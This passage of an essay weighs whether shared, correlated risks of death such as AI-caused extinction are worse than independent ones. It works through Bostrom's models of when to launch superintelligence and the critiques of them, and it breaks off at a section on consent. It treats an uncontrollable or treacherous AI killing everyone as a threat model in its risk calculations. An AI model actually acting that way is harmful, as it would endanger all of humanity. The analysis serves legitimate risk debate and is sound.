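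Three imaginary camps each have 100 children, and each child faces a 1 percent risk of death over the summer. At the swimming camp, the children may have separate accidents, and one child's death doesn't make another's more likely. The average is one death a summer, and the chance of a summer without any is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. At the bus camp, all the children ride one bus, which has a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone on board. At the lottery camp, one child chosen by lot dies every summer.

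| Camp | Nobody dies | One child dies | Between 2 and 99 die | All 100 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 37% | 37% | 26% | practically never |
| Bus | 99% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Lottery | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A parent with one child has no reason to prefer any of these camps, since the child's risk is the same at all of them. A parent with two children does have something to choose between. If each child's risk of death is *p* and the correlation between their risks is *ρ*, the chance of losing both is

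*p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two people each face a 1 percent risk of death, the chance that both die is 1 in 10,000 at the swimming camp, where the correlation between their risks is zero, and 1 in 100 at the bus camp, where it is one. A correlation of one half gives about 1 in 200. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) prove in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that when two people's individual risks stay fixed, more correlation always widens the spread of possible death tolls without changing the average.

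If 8 billion people each faced an independent 1 percent risk of death, about 80 million would die, give or take some 9,000. The chance that nobody would die, written as a decimal, has nearly 35 million zeros before the first nonzero digit. If they all shared a single 1 percent risk, there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody died and a 1 percent chance that everybody did.

So the independent version is a guaranteed disaster that would more than double the about 60 million deaths in an ordinary year. But humanity would survive it, and could survive it every year as long as enough children were born. Someone who mainly wants to avoid deaths this year might well prefer the shared risk, while someone who mainly wants humanity to continue should prefer the independent one.

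### The last survivors

The main argument that the shared risk is worse comes from Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. Let *N* be the number of people alive and *F* the further loss, measured in lives, if nobody is left to have descendants. The expected loss is 0.01*N* if each person faces a separate 1 percent risk of death, and 0.01(*N* + *F*) if there is a 1 percent risk that everyone dies together. The difference is 1 percent of *F*, so anyone who thinks *F* is very large must think the shared risk is far worse.

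On a person-affecting view, *F* is close to zero and the two risks are about equally bad. *F* may not be exactly zero, because many people alive today want their families, languages and unfinished work to outlast them.

Most people do not share Parfit's judgement when they first hear the question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put versions of his comparison to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to recover. More did when the victims were an animal species, or when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences. This suggests that many had considered the deaths but not what would come afterwards, which gives Parfit some support. However, drawing people's attention to the distant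 future also leads them towards that answer.

Some people don't think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), about 69 percent of American and 70 percent of Chinese participants said that extinction within the next century would be bad, while between a fifth and a quarter in each country called it neither good nor bad. It is hard to believe that so many would feel the same about the deaths of their own children, so they may have imagined a peaceful dying out, or barely imagined extinction at all.

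Survivors also matter because somebody has to carry on the work of those who die. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses the example of the American president and vice-president, who avoid travelling on the same plane, to explain why people may want to split a risk. Suppose each flight has a 1 percent chance of crashing. If they fly together, the chance that both die is 1 percent. If they fly separately, the chance of losing both falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 1.99 percent. The government accepts nearly twice the chance of a death so that someone will almost certainly be left to govern.

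Survivors can also learn from a disaster. Texas rewrote its camp safety laws after the flood at Camp Mystic, but nobody could do the same after an extinction. A shared risk also gives less warning. The swimming camp has a 63 percent chance of at least one death in its first summer and a 99 percent chance within five summers. The bus camp has a 95 percent chance of no deaths in five summers and a 61 percent chance of none in fifty. Parents comparing the two records after five summers would almost certainly avoid the swimming camp and would probably think the bus camp was safe. People can check the record for extinction only if it hasn't happened, so they will always find a clean one.

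### Betting everything

Gamblers have a rule against staking all their money, however good the odds. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what stake makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability *q* and otherwise loses it, the best stake is a fraction 2*q* − 1 of the gambler's money. With a 99 percent chance of winning, the gambler stakes 98 percent and keeps 2 percent back.

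The gambler who stakes everything each time does better on average, because every bet multiplies the expected amount by 1.98. But the chance of having any money left after 500 bets is below 1 percent. The average is enormous only because, in those rare cases, the gambler has doubled the money 500 times.

Under this rule, a civilisation can take many good bets on technology, including some that go badly wrong, as long as it never stakes its own existence. A failed reactor or a harmful drug kills people, and the survivors then do things differently. An uncontrollable superintelligence would put all of humanity at stake. Nobody can hold back 2 percent of humanity from that bet, unless perhaps a settlement on another planet could survive without Earth.

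The LessWrong post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that Kelly's rule follows from valuing wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same, and not from bets being repeated, as is often claimed. A gambler who valued every dollar equally would be right to stake everything on each favourable bet, and would usually end up with nothing. Under logarithmic utility, having nothing is infinitely bad, so the rule forbids any chance of ruin, even one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Almost nobody accepts that standard for extinction. The rule is therefore more useful for explaining why total loss deserves special weight than for deciding how much weight to give it.

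Kelly's rule against betting everything applies only to an AI system that might kill everyone. Most AI research, such as work on a better chess program, puts nobody's survival at stake, and a society that followed Kelly could raise its stakes gradually as earlier projects turned out well. But if humanity faces other dangers that only advanced AI could remove, refusing to build it is also a bet with everyone's survival.

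### Why a shared fate can look better

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, knowing that one has a fatal defect but not which one. Each person has a 25 percent chance of dying however they split up. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75 percent chance that they all live and a 25 percent chance that they all die, leaving nobody in the family to mourn. Schelling thought they should fly together and that society should encourage them to.

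The same reasoning applies to extinction. The camp is terrible partly because we think of the parents afterwards, and extinction would leave no bereaved parents. This only slightly weakens the inference from one child to everyone, because a child's death is bad mostly for what the child loses, and every child would lose that in an extinction too.

A preference for fairness can also conflict with a wish to avoid large death tolls. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that anyone who prefers to spread risk equally must be willing to gamble on the number of deaths. Suppose a camp has a job that is certain to kill the one child who does it. Dividing the danger into independent 1 percent risks for 100 children would be fairer, but it would create a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths.

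Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, and Bernard and colleagues argue that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, where risks are usually correlated. In the lottery camp, the risks are not independent: every child has the same 1 percent risk, but never more than one dies. Risk can therefore be equal without any chance of losing everyone, and Keeney's result gives no reason to prefer the bus.

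Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a stronger defence of shared risks by considering how people end up as well as their chances at the start. After the bus journey, all the children are alive or all are dead, so none is worse off than another. At the other camps, some children usually die while the rest go home. He concludes that when everyone is sure to end up equally well off, the population is like one person taking a risk, and society should judge the risk as its members judge it for themselves.

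The camp comparison depends on this principle. If each person would refuse to take a 1 percent risk of death for what a technology offers, society should refuse the same risk when everyone shares it. But the principle also implies that if everyone would accept the gamble for themselves, the fact that all would die together gives society no reason to overrule them.

The economist's way of measuring inequality makes the disagreement precise. Count a living child as 1 and a dead child as 0. To penalise inequality, take the average of the children's square roots in each possible outcome, square it, and then average over the outcomes. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, points out that the same function can instead penalise catastrophe. In that case, first find the average well-being in each outcome, and then apply the square roots to the outcomes instead of the children. For the three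 camps, the two methods give these scores, where 1 means that every child is certain to survive:

| Camp | Penalty for unequal outcomes | Penalty for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 0.9802 | 0.9900 |
| Bus | 0.9900 | 0.9801 |
| Lottery | 0.9801 | 0.9900 |

Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will treat the swimming camp as nearly twice as bad as the bus camp, and someone who dislikes catastrophes will do the reverse. Bovens suggests that the choice between these views should depend on what people stand to lose. It seems unfair for one person to bear a ruinous medical bill alone, but when the worst result is death, avoiding the outcome in which everyone dies may matter more.

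That seems right for extinction. Equality has little value to a child on the bus, who gains nothing from the deaths of the other 99. The better argument for the bus is that it leaves a 99 percent chance that no one dies, the highest possible when each child's risk is 1 percent.

Fleurbaey thinks the wish to avoid catastrophe is attractive only because a disaster for one generation may prevent later ones from existing. He sets this worry aside by including everyone who matters, future people too, in a population of fixed size. But extinction determines whether there will be any future people. His argument is therefore persuasive for disasters on the scale of a bus, a ship or perhaps a town, but it doesn't answer Parfit's reason for treating extinction differently.

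### What people choose in experiments

Economists call people catastrophe averse if, of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one whose death toll varies less. Most experiments suggest that people are not catastrophe averse, although safety engineers have often assumed that the public is. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list from studies of life-and-death choices, 13 showed that people preferred or accepted the more catastrophic option, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

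In one of these studies, researchers asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Twenty percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23 percent wanted to concentrate on large accidents.

People seem to give such answers for several reasons. Some would rather take a gamble in which everyone might live than condemn anyone to certain death. In another study, participants held the authorities responsible for a run of small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck. People's emotional response also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so 1,000 deaths do not feel ten times as bad as 100. The first reason is a moral view that deserves some respect, but the last looks more like a mistake.

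The wording of the question can reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save exactly 200 people, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the options were described by the number of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, but when the same options were described by the number of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. In a later version that gave both numbers, the result fell in between, with 43 percent choosing the certain option.

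Experiments have produced contradictory results about which kind of risk people prefer. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), by Hammerton and colleagues, asked whether it was better to lose one unidentified member of a group or to expose every member to a small independent risk. For a group of 100 people, 100 of the 118 participants preferred the single certain death. When other researchers repeated the test, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risk.

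Catastrophe aversion also depends on the kind of danger. One survey found strong aversion for a nuclear accident, while another found none for road deaths. This fits Slovic's finding that nuclear power evokes far more dread than everyday hazards. AI would probably evoke similar dread, so the results from roads and railways may not apply to it.

We can also learn little about extinction from these studies. Most of them involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, which wouldn't stop a country from functioning. Cass Sunstein considered a much larger loss. He compared three environmental problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths: one will certainly kill 200 people, one has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the last problem first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a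 million times the damage of losing 200 people. He feared that many people would put it last because its probability is so low. Even in his example, though, a third of Americans and everyone in other countries would survive.

People can fail to prevent a shared danger even when they all have the same interest in preventing it. In a laboratory game, each player in a group of six received €40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the group raised €120, its members kept the money they had left; otherwise, they faced a 90 percent chance of all losing it together. If every player had paid €2 a round, each would have kept €20 for certain, compared with an average of €4 if nobody paid. Only five of the ten groups avoided the disaster. Rheinberger and Treich report that groups did much better in later experiments that let players talk to one another.

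### When the risk is repeated

Each new model release may expose everyone to the risk again. Häggström warns that a small risk per model adds up over a few dozen releases. This assumes that each release carries its own chance of catastrophe, just as each bus journey carries its own chance of a crash.

But a 1 percent credence about the next release can come from very different beliefs. One person may think that every release has a real 1 percent chance of going wrong. Another may think there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is treacherous, in which case each release carries a 10 percent risk, and a 90 percent chance that it is harmless. A third may believe that everything depends on one unknown fact, such as whether a system of this kind can be controlled at all, and that the first release will settle it. All three would give the next release a 1 percent risk, but their totals soon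 diverge:

| Belief about the risk | After 10 releases | After 35 | After 69 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate 1% each time | 9.6% | 29.7% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
| A 10% chance that each release carries a 10% risk | 6.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| One unknown fact, settled by the first release | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

To someone who suspects the technology is treacherous, each safe release is also evidence that it isn't. After ten safe releases, the chance that it is treacherous falls from 10 percent to 3.7 percent, and the risk from the eleventh falls to about 0.4 percent. This assumes that people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute because nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative.

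The risks from rival companies' releases may overlap in the same way. If ten companies each run a 1 percent risk, but use similar training methods that share one fatal flaw, the total risk could be close to 1 percent instead of 9.6 percent. This similarity lowers the total, but it also means that a second company's model may be no protection if the first one fails.

Safe releases are much weaker evidence that the next release will be safe if the models keep getting more capable. A bridge that has carried a thousand bicycles may still collapse under a lorry, and we can learn little from models too weak to take control of anything about the first one that could. The risk may also rise with each release. If it starts at 1 percent and grows by a tenth each time, to 1.1 percent and then 1.21 percent, the cumulative chance of disaster passes 50 percent by the 22nd release. If safety research instead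 halves the risk with each release, the cumulative chance never reaches 2 percent.

A limit on total risk therefore leaves very little for each release if there are many. If 69 independent releases are to stay within a total risk of 1 percent, each can carry a risk of only about 0.015 percent, or 146 micromorts for every person alive. Aaronson's 2 percent limit applies to AI development as a whole, so a single model with a 2 percent risk would use up all of it.

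## Is building superintelligence more like risky surgery?

In the camp comparison, people can avoid the danger by staying at home. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that no one has such a safe option, because everyone alive is already going to die, most within a few decades, and superintelligence might prevent this. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a slowly rising daily risk of death. The operation may kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient would live many more years in better health.

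### If nobody builds it, everyone dies

Yudkowsky and his fellow AI safety researcher Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. He expects a superintelligence that shares human goals to cure diseases, restore old people to youthful health, and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. Giving it up would leave those dangers in place, so he sees both building it and not building it as dangerous. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, which offers the player nothing worth having.

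His simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

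(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

For someone with 40 years left to live, building superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk of death below 97.1 percent, if survivors could expect to live about 1,400 more years. This break-even risk comes from an expected-value calculation that measures outcomes in years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. A 1 percent risk would reduce the same person's life expectancy by about five months, so any larger gain would justify it by this measure.

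Average life expectancy does not show who gets the extra years. Suppose a successful launch gave a few people 1,400 extra years each and everyone else none. At a 1 percent risk, the average would still rise if those people numbered about 2.4 million, or 0.03 percent of humanity. The other 99.97 percent would have risked their lives without benefiting. Bostrom discusses differences between old and young, and rich and poor, but his models assume that everyone gets the treatment.

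### When to operate

A heart patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Bostrom's second model adds this option. Each year of waiting lets researchers make the technology safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, and *k* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. The best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to

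*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

This formula is nearly the same as the one for a humanity threatened by other dangers, *r*/(*r* + *k*), but it uses people's ordinary death rate instead of the yearly risk of extinction. It includes a small correction for *m*<sub>1</sub> because people who wait at least live through another ordinary year. With 40 years of remaining life, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula puts the launch at a risk of 18.6 percent.

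The best waiting times for different starting risks are as follows:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% at the start | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | 31 years |
| 10% | no wait | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | no wait | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
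| 99% | 7 weeks | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where this one gives 31. A LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model found that 14.3 was a misprint. Waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. They are shorter when it improves very fast, because the safety work is soon finished, and when it hardly improves at all, because waiting then achieves little.

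If the risk of death is 1 percent, as in the camp comparison, waiting is worthwhile only if researchers can remove nearly all of that risk within a year. So on this model, the camp comparison is wrong even when a safer launch is possible later.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait, though. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the people alive, but his formula has 2.5 percent of them dying each year. This is because it spreads the risk of death evenly over people's remaining years, whereas most people's risk is low now and will be high when they are old. With the real death rate, and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 6 percent, not 18.6 percent. Someone who starts from a 20 percent risk should then wait about a decade, not eight months. If the risk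 starts at 1 percent, launching immediately is still best unless the risk falls by half or more each year.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing value

Few people would value their thousandth year of life as much as their next one, so Bostrom adds three cumulative refinements. He first applies an annual discount rate of 3 percent to future years of life. He then makes life after a successful launch twice as good. Finally, he lets extra years add less and less value, using a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. In the table below, the second column follows from his formulas, and the last two are his results when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

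| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | no wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters most. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth only 33 of today's years, while the 40 years people can already expect to live are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, so the break-even risk of death falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

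The prospect of a better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, it would be worth waiting at any risk above 34 percent, because the better life would be, the more people would lose if the launch failed. Impatience favours delay when the only benefit is a longer life, since most of that benefit lies far in the future, but it favours launching sooner when life would improve straight away.

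Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not change the overall picture, but the aversion he models is mild. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 and no discounting would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for the same gain, which is almost as reckless. Most parents who refuse the camp are surely far more cautious than that.

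With all three refinements, the best policy is to launch at a risk of about 20 percent if safety improves by 10 percent a year, and at about 4 percent if it improves by 50 percent a year. The risk at launch falls below the camp's 1 percent only if researchers remove 99 percent of the danger each year, or if the initial risk was already 1 percent or less.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom also separates the time it takes to build one from any pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The first 16 months remove nearly half of the risk,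 and the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 16 months, which lowers the risk at launch to about 10 percent.

The model also covers the case where society can choose how fast to build the system. If a superintelligence is five years away and the risk is 20 percent, the best policy in the model, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build it immediately and then pause for the same 16 months.

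The plan depends on a company being willing to stop when its system is most valuable and its rivals are closest behind. It also assumes that the burst of safety progress will come even if people built the system hastily. A patient who hurries to the hospital can still refuse the operation, but a company may not be able to keep a dangerous system running for tests without risking harm.

Tests could make the pause more useful. In another version of the model, nobody knows whether the starting risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times in five. Even such crude tests help. In one scenario they extend the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another they bring the launch forward by two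 years and slightly raise the risk. But the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, and would be no use for enforcing a limit of 1 percent.

Medical progress would lengthen the pause by lowering the risk of dying during it. Bostrom imagines that within five years researchers find a way to slow age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years.

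Bostrom warns that a pause could also go badly. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another one when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in one dangerous jump when the pause ends, or a short pause may become a permanent ban. He prefers that the leading company spend its lead on safety, but he puts that lead at a few months at most. These risks are reasons to design a pause well and time it late. Similar reasons apply to a heart patient, who might postpone surgery until it was no longer possible. But Bostrom gives no probability for any of these outcomes, so they don't show that a pause would do more harm than an early launch.

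### What people want besides their own years

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and only the length and quality of their lives. He leaves future generations for later work, which he says may never get done. He also states that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he asked readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

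Much of the discussion there was about what Bostrom had left out. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A count of life-years includes none of this. Bostrom replied that he was only working out what one part of a more complicated morality would imply, not defending the view as correct. His paper does consider love for other people, but he thinks its effects may roughly cancel out. For example, a grandmother may want to delay a launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry it for hers.

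That answer doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed imagining that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but Bostrom's model would count it as no loss. Habryka compared the model's outlook to a sociopath's, and added that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, and the survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not find extinction uniquely bad, somewhat supports him. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

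Another reader measured how much this matters by rerunning the timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

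If we extend the calculation, waiting until the risk fell to the camp's limit of 1 percent would take about 28 years. Half of the people alive today would die in that time under the model's assumptions, or about a fifth at the present death rate. That would be a terrible loss, but average life expectancy in the model would still be about 700 years. Someone can therefore accept the surgery comparison and still insist on 1 percent, provided that waiting makes the technology safer.

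### Who answers for the 97 percent?

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor and the slogan about the harbour to support faster development, then fall back on the paper's narrow assumptions when challenged. The metaphor spread quickly. In February 2026, the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract mentions the focus on existing people, but not the statement that the analysis supports no particular policy.

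Bostrom writes in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. One reader concluded that his simplest model then gives the same score to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but by Parfit's reasoning the first is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

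Bostrom answered that the model shows only that building superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group of people differently from letting technology advance. Both replies are sound, but the paper's wording undermines the first. The 97 percent figure appears in a table whose title uses the phrase "acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting". The paper also calls it "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version calls this only "plausible".

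In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of evading responsibility. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation. Häggström thinks a philosopher must answer for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for a future that may never come. He also doubts that real people share the preferences in the model. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent.

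Bostrom defended himself on LessWrong by saying that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view they don't hold. His earlier papers did so for the opposite view, which counts all possible future people, and one of them found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. This is a fair defence of the mathematics. A conditional result is not dishonest just because somebody may misuse it, and people who already favour speed for the sake of the sick deserve to see their reasoning worked out. But Bostrom states the surgery comparison without any condition, as the appropriate way to think about superintelligence, so he needs to defend the assumptions behind it as well as list them.

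### A better bet for the dying

The patients in Bostrom's comparison may have other treatments. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it a false dichotomy. They would like humanity to build it eventually, once we know how to do so safely. In the meantime, they say, researchers can pursue gene therapy and cancer vaccines with the help of narrow AI systems that don't threaten humanity. People who will die too soon to benefit could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain.

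Bostrom agreed on LessWrong that better preservation or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks existing preservation methods have a decent chance of working, but hardly anyone has used them in decades, and he expects social obstacles to remain formidable. People would accept longevity medicine more easily, but progress has been slow.

Whether preservation or a launch is the better bet for a dying person depends on how dangerous the launch would be. If it had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, preservation would be better if it had more than a 5 percent chance of working. If the launch had a 1 percent risk, preservation would need more than a 99 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rushed launch would almost certainly kill everyone, so they can easily conclude that preservation is the better bet, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the camp's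 figure.

Preservation could still change the best time to launch. If everyone used it and it worked half the time, the expected loss from each death during the wait would be halved. In Bostrom's first timing model, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, the highest risk worth taking today would fall from 18.6 percent to about 10 percent. Other ways of extending life would have a similar effect. A commenter complained that Bostrom examines what would happen if ordinary medicine cured ageing, but never estimates how likely that is. This is a serious gap, because the paper's main reason for hurrying is that people will otherwise die of old age.

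### What each comparison hides

Bostrom's patient has months to live, but the average person in his model has 40 years left. Very few people alive today are as close to death as someone who needs urgent heart surgery. Heart surgery is also much safer than the launches he considers, since a coronary bypass kills only about 1 or 2 percent of patients. The comparison is therefore a good argument that people may reasonably accept the camp's 1 percent risk for a large enough benefit. It gives far less support to a risk of 20 or 50 percent, which surgeons would consider only for a patient with almost no other hope.

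Bypass surgery also has a long record, whereas building a superintelligence would be more like performing the first human heart transplant in 1967. The patient lived for 18 days, and other surgeons learned from the death and improved the operation, but nobody could learn from a failure that caused human extinction.

A patient who dies in surgery leaves a family behind, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill the family too, including any healthy children. The patient also chooses the operation, and Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

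The camp comparison leaves out people for whom staying at home isn't safe. If a camp could cure leukaemia but killed 1 percent of the children who went there, parents would be right to send a child who was dying of leukaemia, but not a healthy one. Each family could decide for itself about the camp, but a superintelligence would be launched for everyone or no one.

Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He suggests that society may have reason to give extra weight to those who are worse off, which would bring the launch forward. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Adopting that view would protect the young and delay the launch considerably.

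He rejects it partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

The camp comparison almost entirely leaves out delay, though many parents would naturally choose it. A family that likes the camp can ask the owners to fix whatever kills the children and come back next summer, and their healthy child loses only one holiday. Delaying superintelligence is more like postponing surgery. Nearly everyone alive today would survive a pause of two or three years and could still benefit afterward, but about 62 million people would die in each of those years, some of whom superintelligence might have saved.

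### How far the answer depends on the baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the launch. In the camp comparison it is a safe summer, and in Bostrom's simplest model it is certain death within a normal lifespan. Neither is quite right if people can launch the same technology later at a lower risk, because the relevant danger is then the one they face while they wait.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already compared the danger of launching a superintelligence with the other threats to humanity that it might remove. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that selfish people who cared about their own survival would gamble more. Bostrom instead counts each person's own risk of death in his timing model.

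The effect is large. The table below applies both approaches to a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The ages are based on American death rates for 2024.

| Whose danger counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Highest risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-year-old | 0.01% | none |
| A 30-year-old | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| Humanity, if other dangers could end it | 0.1% | about 1% |
| A 45-year-old | 0.28% | 2% |
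| Everyone alive, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 6% |
| A 62-year-old | 1.0% | 8% |
| The average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% |
| An 80-year-old | 4.6% | 30% |

A ten-year-old American gains nothing from hurrying the launch of superintelligence, because American children are already less likely to die in a given year than people would be after a successful launch. The camp's 1 percent risk of death is too high for a 30-year-old but acceptable for a 45-year-old. So a parent and child could apply the same formula and disagree without either making a mistake.

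These figures count only the length of life. If life after the launch were twice as good and people discounted the future at 3 percent a year, the limit would rise for everyone, and even the ten-year-old should accept a risk of up to about 11 percent. A healthy child's case for waiting therefore depends on how good childhood already is. Parents who are happy with their children's lives have little reason to accept that risk, but a family that cannot afford food or medicine may see it differently.

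The baseline also depends on who is deciding. If one company gives up superintelligence while its rivals carry on, its employees and their children face nearly the same danger as before, so the company can truthfully say that stopping isn't safe. A group of governments that could stop all the companies together can't use this excuse. Even for a single company, it is weaker than it sounds, because joining a race can make the others hurry.

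How much risk to accept therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce a delay and use it well. Bostrom's simplest model, which counts life-years, favors an immediate launch at a risk of up to 97 percent if the only alternative is a permanent ban. That limit falls to about 6 percent, at today's death rate, if governments can hold back the launch while researchers reduce the danger by a tenth each year.

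## Can anyone consent to a risk on behalf of everyone?

A climber who takes a 1 percent risk of death on Everest does nothing wrong, but someone who secretly gave one climber in a hundred a faulty rope would go to prison. The danger to each climber is the same, but only the first consented to it. That consent is convincing because the climber knows the risk, can refuse it, gains something from taking it, and is the one who could die.

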